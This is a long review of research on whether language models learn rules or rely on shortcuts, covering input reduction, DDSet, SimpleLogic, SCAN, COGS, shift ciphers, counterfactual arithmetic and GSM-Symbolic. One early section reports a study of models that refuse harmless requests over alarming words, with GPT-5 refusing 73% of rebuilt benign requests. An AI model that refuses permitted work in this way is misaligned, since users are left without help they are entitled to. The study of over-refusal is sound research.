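Some studies shorten an input while preserving the model's answer instead of a failure. In 2018, Feng and colleagues deleted words from the inputs of language-processing models for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The remaining words were often nonsense to a human reader. In 2021, Rabin and colleagues used delta debugging in a similar way on models that analyse programs, and found that the predictions often depended heavily on a few features of the code's syntax.

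These results fit the idea that models rely on shortcuts, but they don't prove it. A nonsense input has no correct answer, but a model limited to fixed options has to choose one. It may still use the rest of the sentence when the sentence makes sense. Reducing inputs within a grammar avoids this problem because every candidate is a valid input with a correct answer.

Alfageeh and colleagues applied delta debugging to a worked example inside a prompt. The example showed how to turn programming instructions into logical formulas. The researchers deleted parts of it while six models still gave the same output on two test problems. On average, they could remove 65% of the characters, with a range of 38% to 87% across models and settings. The models mostly needed the labels and logical expressions, not the ordinary prose. The study started from a single example of 1,749 characters, so other prompts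 may not shrink as much.

Zhou and colleagues shortened harmless requests that models refuse. They deleted whole sentences until one was left, then individual words, as long as the model still refused. This reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", a question about stopping a computer program, to the single word "kill". A question about writing a misleading email for a security training exercise was reduced to "create misleading". A small language model classified each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched those of human judges on 394 of 400 replies.

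Reducing a request took only about 11 queries on a set of short questions and 18 on a set of longer ones, averaged over six models. The researchers collected 994 fragments from GPT-5 alone. All of them concerned safety topics such as fraud, weapons or hacking, so the refusals apparently don't depend on arbitrary words.

This is good evidence that alarming words can be enough to trigger a refusal. It is weaker evidence that the model handles those words wrongly, because the shortened request may no longer be harmless. Without the training exercise as context, refusing to "create misleading" something may be reasonable. To show that the model gave the word too much weight, the tester has to put it back into clearly harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues did this by generating new requests around pairs of fragments and filtering out the unsafe ones. GPT-5 refused 73% of the requests built from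 the longer questions. Even this result is only indirect evidence about rule learning, because there is no exact rule for what a model should refuse.

### From one failure to a class of failures

A single shrunk input such as `--3` doesn't show whether the 3 matters. Gopinath and colleagues address this with DDSet, an algorithm that turns one failing input into a pattern. Their example is a calculator that fails on doubled brackets. DDSet first reduces `1 + ((2 * 3 / 4))` to an input such as `((4))`. It then goes through the derivation tree from the top, replacing each part with random alternatives of the same kind. If every valid replacement still fails, the part doesn't matter and DDSet puts the general symbol in its place. Replacing the whole expression gives inputs such as `2 + 3`, which pass, so DDSet keeps the outer structure. Replacing the `4` inside the brackets always gives another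 failure, so the pattern is `((<expr>))`.

A second step checks that the parts are independent. In `--3 + --4`, replacing either half leaves a doubled minus in the other, so the failure persists and both halves look irrelevant. When DDSet replaces both together, the failure disappears, so it examines each half more closely. When the same variable has to appear twice in an input, DDSet also tries changing both copies together.

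DDSet can't generalise the 3 in `--3` to any digit, because `--0` passes. The tester should count such inputs, on which the heuristic happens to be right, as unresolved. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which digits DDSet samples. With ten random digits, there is a 35% chance that none of them is zero and DDSet accepts the pattern anyway.

The other problem is that the small grammar has no symbol for a factor that doesn't begin with a minus. The model fails on `--` followed by a digit, a plus sign or most bracketed expressions, but not on `--` followed by one more minus. Without that symbol, no single pattern can describe all these cases. Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues (2020) use a different approach in Alhazen, which looks for input features associated with a given behaviour. For the doubled-minus model, a useful feature would be whether the input contains an even-length run of minus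 signs.

DDSet also needs a test that always gives the same result for the same input. If a model fails on each instance of a pattern 90% of the time, the chance that twenty instances all fail when each is run once is only 12%. A tester can run each instance several times and look for repeated failures, or accept the pattern if most instances fail.

Shrinking many failures from different starting points can also help show whether they share a cause. *Reducing Weird Tests* (MacIver, 2020) discusses a function that scrambles three numbers much as a hash does, so whether an input fails has no simple relation to its size or form. On different runs, Hypothesis shrank failing inputs to (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) and (−114, −114, −26354). If a language model's failures depended on its inputs in a similarly complicated way, the shrunk results would vary too. But if a hundred unrelated expressions all shrink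 to two minus signs and a digit, their failures probably have the same cause.

### Testing the suspected heuristic on fresh inputs

The failures that suggested a heuristic can't also confirm it, so the tester needs new inputs. The most informative are those on which rival explanations predict different answers. Here are three that all fit the failure on `--3`:

| Suspected heuristic | `--3` | `----3` | `- -3` |
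|---|---|---|---|
| Any run of minus signs counts as one minus | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Exactly two minus signs count as one minus | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| The characters `--`, written together, count as one minus | −3 | 3 | 3 |

The correct answer is 3 in every column. The third heuristic would be plausible for a model that reads `--` as a single token, and adding a space between the signs is enough to test it.

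The correct answer to `7 * --4 + 5` is 33, but all three heuristics give −23. A model that answers −23, and gives the matching wrong answers on dozens of similar expressions, is very likely using one of the heuristics rather than making random errors. Each expression also needs a matched control without the pattern, such as `-7 * -4 + 5`.

The tester can then run the heuristic on all the original failures and count how many of the model's wrong answers it reproduces exactly. If it reproduces 60 out of 100, the other 40 have some other cause, and the tester shrinks those again.

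## Experiments that train models on generated examples

Researchers who train a model on generated examples know how likely their generator was to produce any given input, and they can search the training set to confirm that a particular combination never appeared. Training on generated data is therefore the cleanest way to tell whether a model learned a rule or only typical cases. However, results from small models trained on a single artificial task, such as the networks Keysers and colleagues used, may not carry over to large pretrained models.

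### Two generators for the same logic puzzles

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early language model, on a set of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle gives some facts, some if-then statements and a query, as in this small example:

```
Alice is tender. Alice is lonely.
If tender, then homely. If homely and lonely, then proud.
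Query: Alice is proud?
```

The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and statements, and "false" otherwise. Here it is true, and the proof has a depth of 2 because proving "proud" requires first proving "homely". A SimpleLogic puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, at most four times as many statements, and a depth of 0 to 6. Each statement has one to three conditions.

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT is able to solve all these puzzles by working out suitable weights for the network by hand. Their version starts from the facts, marks the conclusion of every statement whose conditions are all marked, and repeats. The network's first layer puts each statement into a standard form with three conditions, adding always-true ones where needed. Each later layer performs one round of marking. It looks up the three conditions, gets a value of at least 0.8 for each marked one and at most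 0.2 for each unmarked one, and adds the values to get s. It then computes:

```
conclusion = 10 × [max(0, s - 2.3) - max(0, s - 2.4)]
```

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any condition fails, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. A network with n layers can therefore handle proofs of up to n − 2 steps. The hand-built BERT solved every puzzle up to depth ten, so if a trained BERT fails on these puzzles, the network's size isn't the reason.

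The researchers wrote two generators. One, which they call Rule-Priority, picks facts and statements at random and then works out the answer. The other, Label-Priority, first decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and statements that fit. Below, these are the statements-first and answers-first generators. Both can produce every puzzle in the space, and each supplied 80,000 puzzles at each depth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by depth:

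| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements-first | Statements-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Statements-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Statements-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
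| Both | Answers-first, slightly changed | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Proof length can't explain these gaps. The model trained on answers-first puzzles solved 99.0% of six-step puzzles from the same generator, but only 53.0% of two-step puzzles from the other generator. Training on both kinds seemed to solve the problem, but accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2%, not much better than a coin toss, when the researchers changed the answers-first generator so that puzzles had more alternative proofs.

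Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". That is fair as a claim about puzzles up to depth six, since a model that had learned the rule would do about equally well on both generators' puzzles. But the model trained on statements-first puzzles still solved 99.3% of the other generator's two-step puzzles, so it had learned something about short proofs that carried over.

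### Counting the statements

One heuristic BERT could use was to count the statements. Adding a statement can make a query provable but can't make a provable query unprovable, so puzzles with more statements more often have the answer "true". In the statements-first data, the answer was "true" for 50% of the puzzles with 38 statements and 93% of those with 80.

To test whether BERT used the number of statements to predict the answer, the researchers rebuilt the data so that "true" and "false" were equally common at every number of statements up to 80. The original model's accuracy at depth six fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the rebalanced puzzles. A model trained on rebalanced data scored 68.1% at depth six on the answers-first puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the original model. BERT therefore did use the count, but rebalancing closed less than a third of the gap between the two generators.

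Removing every such regularity is impractical. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "true", and p is more than half. Balancing them means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones, so the generator has to produce k times as many puzzles as the tester will keep:

```
k = 1 / (2 × (1 - p))
```

About 91% of statements-first puzzles with 15 facts are true, and k is about 5.5. Among those that also have a certain average statement length, 97.5% are true and k is 20. Among those that also have exactly 58 statements, 99.1% are true and k is about 56.

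When every puzzle is equally likely to be chosen, more than 99.99% of the sampled puzzles have the maximum size of 30 adjectives and 120 statements. With 30 adjectives there are 122,670 possible statements, so each added statement multiplies the number of possible lists of statements by 122,670. Any useful generator therefore has to choose some puzzles more often than uniform sampling would, and a model can learn from the regularities this creates.

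### New uses of familiar words

The SimpleLogic experiments changed how often each kind of puzzle appeared, while other experiments leave one kind of input out of training altogether. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, the dataset on which Keysers and colleagues later measured compound divergence. It has 20,910 artificial commands, such as "jump twice", which means JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update an internal memory, to translate commands into actions. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy.

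The networks did much worse when the researchers left out a whole class of commands. When "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in all kinds of combinations, the best network got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. Accuracy was 90.3% in the same test with "turn left", probably because the left-turn action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", which were still in training. Accuracy on "jump" rose to 77.8% when training included 16 combined "jump" commands, and to 88.4% with 32.

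The "jump" result may not show a missing rule, because the training data never showed that "jump" behaves like "walk". Lake and Baroni concede that the test may be too opaque for a network that doesn't know jumping and walking are similar actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by Loula and colleagues that avoids this problem by testing new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks did considerably better, but Loula and colleagues still concluded that the networks hadn't learned to combine meanings systematically.

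The errors in the "turn left" test are stronger evidence. One network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". This failure was probably not a slip in a long calculation, since such a slip would be more likely on the longer command.

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) generated English sentences from a probabilistic grammar. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and recurrent networks to translate these sentences into logical formulas. Accuracy was 96% to 99% on new sentences of the same kinds as in training. On 21 kinds of sentence left out of training, average accuracy was between 16% and 35%, depending on the network.

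Many of these cases put a familiar word in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject and in the test as an object. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that a model can handle such cases by learning to fill fixed templates. The harder cases need a new sentence structure. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but in the test they describe subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Accuracy on these harder cases was at or near zero.

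Showing each new word in 100 training examples instead of one helped considerably, but only when familiar words appeared in new positions. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) similarly found that accuracy on new words fell when training included fewer other words used in the same ways.

### When the notation is part of the problem

COGS counts a formula as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly, and its formulas label each person, thing and event with its position number in the sentence. A model could therefore get the structure right and still fail by writing the wrong number. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the notation that strongly affect accuracy, and argues that this challenges the validity of COGS as a test of meaning.

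Some test sentences contain phrases such as "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor", with more levels of nesting than the model saw in training. In 90.3% of its errors on these sentences, the model ended the formula too early. In only 0.5% of the errors was the structure right and the numbering wrong.

Length better explains part of the failure. The longest formula in training has 153 tokens, and the longest correct formula in the test has 480. Even when the structures were familiar, transformers got only 13% of formulas longer than 95 tokens right, so they could have failed on nested phrases because of length, even if they had learned the rule. Recurrent networks got 68% of those long formulas right but only 2% of the more deeply nested phrases, which is better evidence that they hadn't learned the rule for nesting.

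### Tests with formal languages

Formal languages avoid most problems of notation, since the output can be as simple as one symbol. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 networks on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to process them. For example, a machine needs a stack to process brackets that nest to any depth. A stack is a memory that gives access only to the most recently stored item, while a tape gives access to any stored item.

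The scores below are percentages of output symbols right, for the best of ten training runs:

| Task | Guessing | Recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a count is odd or even | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 50 | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic with brackets, giving a remainder | 20 | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
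| Write a string twice | 50 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |

A recurrent network with the right kind of memory usually succeeded, but the transformers failed even on the odd-or-even task, which needs only two states. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the transformers failed because the codes marking each symbol's position take on new values in longer strings. They found that the internal activity for strings of 150 symbols looked completely different from that for strings of 40. Under a stated limit of 40 symbols, none of these failures would be evidence against rule competence.

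A transformer can also fail when only the frequency of the symbols changes. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to simulate 19 finite-state machines on random strings of 100 symbols. One of the machines tracks whether a symbol has occurred an odd or even number of times, like the sign machine described earlier. A recurrent network can update this state after each symbol. A transformer with a few layers can't make 100 updates in a row, but it can count all the occurrences at once and then check whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every finite-state machine with fewer layers than there are symbols in a long string. On new strings with the same symbol frequencies as in training, the best transformer for each machine was more than 99% accurate.

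But the odd-or-even solution works only for totals that the network correctly classifies as odd or even. If the symbol has a 50% chance of appearing at each of 100 positions, totals cluster around 50, and fewer than one string in a billion has a total of 80 or more. Training used at most a million strings. When Liu and colleagues made the symbol more or less common, the transformer's accuracy fell, and its errors were concentrated on totals that were rare in training. A recurrent network remained perfectly accurate, as did a transformer trained to write down the state after each symbol and to attend mainly to recent symbols.

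### Transformers that learn deep grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained transformers the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, only on strings from artificial grammars. The hardest grammars have seven levels and produce strings of up to 729 symbols, using only the digits 1, 2 and 3. Most short stretches of a string could come from several grammar rules, so the networks couldn't rely on local clues. A person might need half an hour to check one string, even with the grammar.

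The trained networks usually completed a new string correctly when given its first 50 symbols, and their probabilities for the next symbol were close to the true ones. They can't have memorised the answers, because the hardest language probably has more than 10^80 strings. This is strong evidence that transformers can learn deeply nested structure.

However, the new strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so this test is comparable to the random split of SCAN, where networks also did well. The generator chose among a symbol's productions with equal probability. Allen-Zhu and Li left out very unlikely productions because these make a grammar harder to learn. The result therefore doesn't show how the networks would handle rare productions, which a fuzzer would use to look for failures.

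Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the networks strings whose first part contained errors. Networks trained only on valid strings performed poorly on these, and adding errors to 10% of the training data improved performance a lot. This test measures robustness rather than rule competence, because no continuation can make such a string valid.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The networks mostly failed when a test required a combination or intermediate value that was rare or absent in training, such as "jump" in a longer command, a phrase attached to a subject, or a count of 80. In the random split of SCAN and in the work of Allen-Zhu and Li, each test input was new as a whole, but its parts had appeared in many similar contexts.

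Both SimpleLogic generators can produce every puzzle, but one may almost never produce the kinds of puzzle that are common in the other's output. A training set of a few hundred thousand puzzles contains a tiny share of the possible puzzles, so the rare kinds may be missing or nearly missing from it. Researchers who say that their training data "covers" a task should therefore report how often each combination occurs.

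Working step by step reduces the problem because each step has few cases. A network that tracks only whether the running total is odd or even needs to learn four cases, two states times two symbols, and all four occur constantly in training. A network that works from the total itself has to learn a separate answer for every possible total. But working step by step isn't enough if the step is unfamiliar. The recurrent networks in the SCAN experiments read one word at a time and still failed on "jump".

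### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers also train pretrained language models on generated problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the problems and gets a reward for correct answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on an 11-billion-parameter model.

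One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four card values into a sum equal to 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was following street directions, with compass points in training and words such as "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current version. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed versions:

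| Task | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

This experiment changes the rule itself, so it tests whether the model follows a new instruction, not whether it applies one rule to unusual inputs. Fine-tuning clearly damaged the model's ability to follow new instructions. The evidence that reinforcement learning taught a general skill is good for navigation but weak for the card game, where the model still failed at least 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning made no progress in the card game without some fine-tuning first, because the model's answers were too disorganised to reward. It also couldn't restore performance on the changed version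 after too much fine-tuning.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) disputes that fine-tuning inherently generalizes worse than reinforcement learning. If every training prompt gives the same card values, a model can ignore that part of the prompt and still get every answer right. Lin found that varying the training prompts produced strong results on new instructions, both in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Training on example solutions that spelled out the reasoning improved results on larger Sokoban grids and five-card hands. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning. The original contrast may therefore be due more to the lack of variety in the fine-tuning data than to the method.

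Lake and Baroni later used much more varied training data. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, each with its own grammar for turning made-up words into sequences of colours. For each language, the network received some example translations and had to translate further strings. Lake and Baroni claim that it combined known parts in new ways at least as well as people do. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* rejects the claim that this is human-like compositional ability. One reason for caution is that a new language from the same family is a typical input for a network trained on thousands of them.

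### When a model trains on the test's generator

A generator is most useful as a test if the model hasn't trained on its output. Once it has, inputs that are unusual in human writing become typical of the model's training data, so a high score on them is no better evidence that the model learned a rule than a high score on school exercises is.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) uses a common setup. A model with 7 billion parameters learns from example solutions to generated Sokoban boards, practises on 10,591 boards by reinforcement learning, and is then tested on 500 held-out boards. Holding boards out prevents the model from recalling their solutions. But if the same generator made all the boards, any regularity it introduced will also be in the test. SimpleLogic shows how large this effect can be, since all its test puzzles were new to BERT. A better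 Sokoban score also doesn't show whether the model improved at anything else.

The evaluation reports the share of boards solved within one, four and 64 attempts. Allowing 64 attempts is very lenient, so that share is a poor measure of whether the model has a reliable procedure.

Training on a generator's output can also teach a model part of the rule that it was missing. Suppose a developer trains the doubled-minus model on a million expressions from the small arithmetic grammar, with the weights given at the start. Runs with an even number of minus signs are common in that data, so training should push the model to drop its old heuristic. The data would also include about 58 runs of exactly ten minus signs, perhaps enough to learn from, but almost certainly no run of twenty. More expressions drawn with the same weights would therefore be a poor test of what the model learned about long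 runs. A tester could instead use a second generator that makes long runs common and keeps the rest of the expression short.

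## Tests that change familiarity and hold difficulty fixed

Some experiments compare inputs that need the same steps under the same rule but differ in familiarity. In the earlier pair, `-2 * -3` and `2 * --3`, only the first looks like common text.

A system that only followed the rule would do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar inputs of the same difficulty, apart from chance. If it made an error at each step with probability e, its accuracy on an input with n steps would be (1 − e)^n, however familiar the input looked. A reliable gap in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model isn't only following the rule.

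The experiments below start from ordinary sentences, sums or school problems and vary them in a fixed way, rather than using a fuzzer in the strict sense.

### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding works the same way for every shift, but some shifts are much more common than others. Internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that 1, 3 and 13 were the most common shifts in a large sample of web text.

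GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was asked to decode sentences written in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It had to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift without working step by step. It got 82% right at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and at least 50% at a shift of 13, but less than 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain this, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3.

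The researchers then kept the shift at 13 and made the answers less likely by replacing words in the sentences with improbable ones of the same length, then shuffling the result. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on the original sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones. Its wrong answers were often likelier text than the correct ones. For example, when a sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own" instead of "owl".

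Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

```
P(answer | coded text)  is proportional to  P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)
```

With a known shift, only one answer could have produced the coded text, so its likelihood as English shouldn't matter. But a model that is unsure of its decoding gives some weight to several answers. If its decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely in that sentence, combining the two will favour "own" by 50 to 1. So a model that has a rough decoding procedure will still do worse on unlikely answers.

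Sorting gave a similar result. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. With numbers, where both orders are common, it got 82% right in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not especially hard in itself.

One objection is that rare forms may split into awkward tokens, since language models read tokens rather than letters. McCoy and his co-authors tested GPT-4's spelling on 1,000 single-token words, and it scored 99.9%. This only partly answers the objection, because coded text breaks into fragments that the test didn't cover. But a shift of 2 produces much the same sort of gibberish as a shift of 13, and a tester can use the same words for both sorting orders, so tokenisation probably doesn't explain the largest gaps.

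### The same tests on a reasoning model

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its 2024 model o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. On five tasks that each had a common and a rare form, o1 scored about the same on both forms.

The gap between common and rare versions of a task returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On the shift cipher, it was better at a shift of 13 than a shift of 12, except when the answers were very likely sentences. Accuracy also still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% to 92% on the cipher.

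o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Using more tokens on an unfamiliar form is compatible with rule competence, provided the model stays within the stated limit.

By 2024, the gap between common and rare forms had closed on easier items but remained on harder ones. o1-preview is now several generations old. If the trend has continued, a tester would need much harder ciphers to find a gap in a current model.

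### Familiar tasks with an altered rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rule of a familiar task while keeping the general procedure. In one of their 11 tasks, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
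|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Working step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Check that the model understood the base | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |

In the check, models had to give the next whole number, which in base 9 means knowing that 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding the instruction can't account for most of its errors in base 9. The tested version of Claude answered only 47.5% correctly, so misunderstanding is harder to rule out as the cause of its errors.

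Wu and his co-authors acknowledge that an unfamiliar base might be harder in itself. For example, base 9 sums have slightly more digits on average. But the extra length can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better in base 8, where sums are longer still. Familiarity is the better explanation, since programmers use bases 8 and 16 and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11.

GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% without worked examples to 88.4% with 16 of them, so it could carry out most of the procedure when the prompt included demonstrations. The lower score shows that GPT-4 didn't apply the procedure reliably without examples, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was unable to.

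In chess, GPT-4 judged whether four-move openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy under the normal setup. Its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped places, even though it correctly answered every question about where the swapped pieces started.

How strongly these results count against rule competence depends on how the tester defines the task. If the task is to add in base 10, GPT-4 met the standard on two-digit sums, and its base-9 scores are irrelevant. If the task is to add in whatever base the prompt states, GPT-4 failed. Testers should decide which task they are testing before they run the test.

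GPT-4's 2023 scores are a poor guide to current models. Researchers still use the task; for example, the benchmark in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes sums in the same bases. The closest newer evidence is the programming experiment in which Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the meanings of operators.

### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems. Because it is public, models may have seen its questions and answers in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template also had conditions, such as divisibility, to keep the answer a whole number. It was in effect a tiny grammar with constraints. The researchers filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models. In another version, they added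 a clause that was meant to make no difference to the answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

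Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models match patterns from training instead of reasoning formally. But new names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models, and a drop could also occur because a model had memorised the answers to a few public questions. It would then score higher on the originals even if it solved all other questions by the rule.

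Chance could also explain many of the smaller drops. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, its score on 100 questions will be off by more than about six points one time in twenty. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the score on the original questions as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, objected that those questions are a sample too. In a revised version of their paper, the researchers accept that the drops aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

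Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight, so the templates hadn't fully held difficulty fixed. In five of the eight, the effect was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompt formats.

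The gap may now appear in other languages instead. MGSM-Pro, a dataset described on Kosei Uemura's Mila page, applies the same approach in nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many of the languages with little training data.

### A clause that shouldn't matter

The drops in accuracy after adding an irrelevant clause are far too large to be chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

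One objection is that readers expect the details in a question to matter. Someone who mentions that five kiwis are small may want them left out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then kept the 117 it classified as irrelevant.

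With all the clauses included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. With only the 117 clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus judged more leniently and kept about 36% of the clauses, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that most of the original drop came from ambiguity. A small effect could remain, because the margin of error is about four points with 117 questions and accuracy near 95%. The filter may also have favoured clauses that are easy to ignore.

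Some of the older errors were unambiguous. One question gave the current prices of school supplies, mentioned that they were 10% cheaper last year, and asked how much Liam should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

### People do worse on unfamiliar forms too

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. People averaged 71%, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. Small changes in content affected both people and models. Both did well when someone turned on a stove with soup on it, but they often failed when the soup was on a table instead, where it should get colder.

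Inattention doesn't fully explain the human errors. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, and some defended their answers. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite earlier work in which people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes judged 798 to be odd.

A familiarity gap is therefore not peculiar to language models. Finding a similar gap in people doesn't show that models have rules, because people may also rely on shortcuts. Studdiford and Lupyan interpret their results this way. The everyday problems are also somewhat ambiguous, so they can't show whether people or models follow an exact rule. Wu and his co-authors suspect that people would handle altered rules well if they had enough time, but they didn't test this.

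### Telling a noisy rule follower from a mixture

When a model does much worse on unfamiliar inputs but still gets many of them right, the gap can have two different explanations. Suppose a model gets 80% of familiar inputs right and 60% of matched unfamiliar ones, and each input takes ten steps. It might follow the rule on both but make errors on about 5% of steps for unfamiliar inputs, compared with 2.2% for familiar ones. Or it might have the same 5% error rate on both, but recall the answers to half of the familiar inputs without working them out.

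Longer inputs can distinguish the two explanations. At forty steps, both predict 13% accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. On familiar inputs, the noisy rule follower would get 41% right, and the model that recalls half the answers would get 56% right, provided recall works as well on long inputs as on short ones.

Wu and his co-authors make a similar argument from longer sums. When the sums went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They read the smaller fall in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. But if the longer sums give twice as many independent chances for error, at the same error rate, accuracy should fall to the square of its earlier value, which is 96.4% in base 10 and 14.9% in base 9. The base 9 result matches this prediction almost exactly and the base 10 result is below it, so these figures don't support the memorisation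 reading.

The errors themselves are often more informative than the error rate. A tester can check whether the same wrong answer recurs over repeated attempts and whether it is the right answer to a more familiar question. For example, a base 10 answer to a base 9 sum would suggest a shortcut, while an answer with one wrong digit would look more like a slip.

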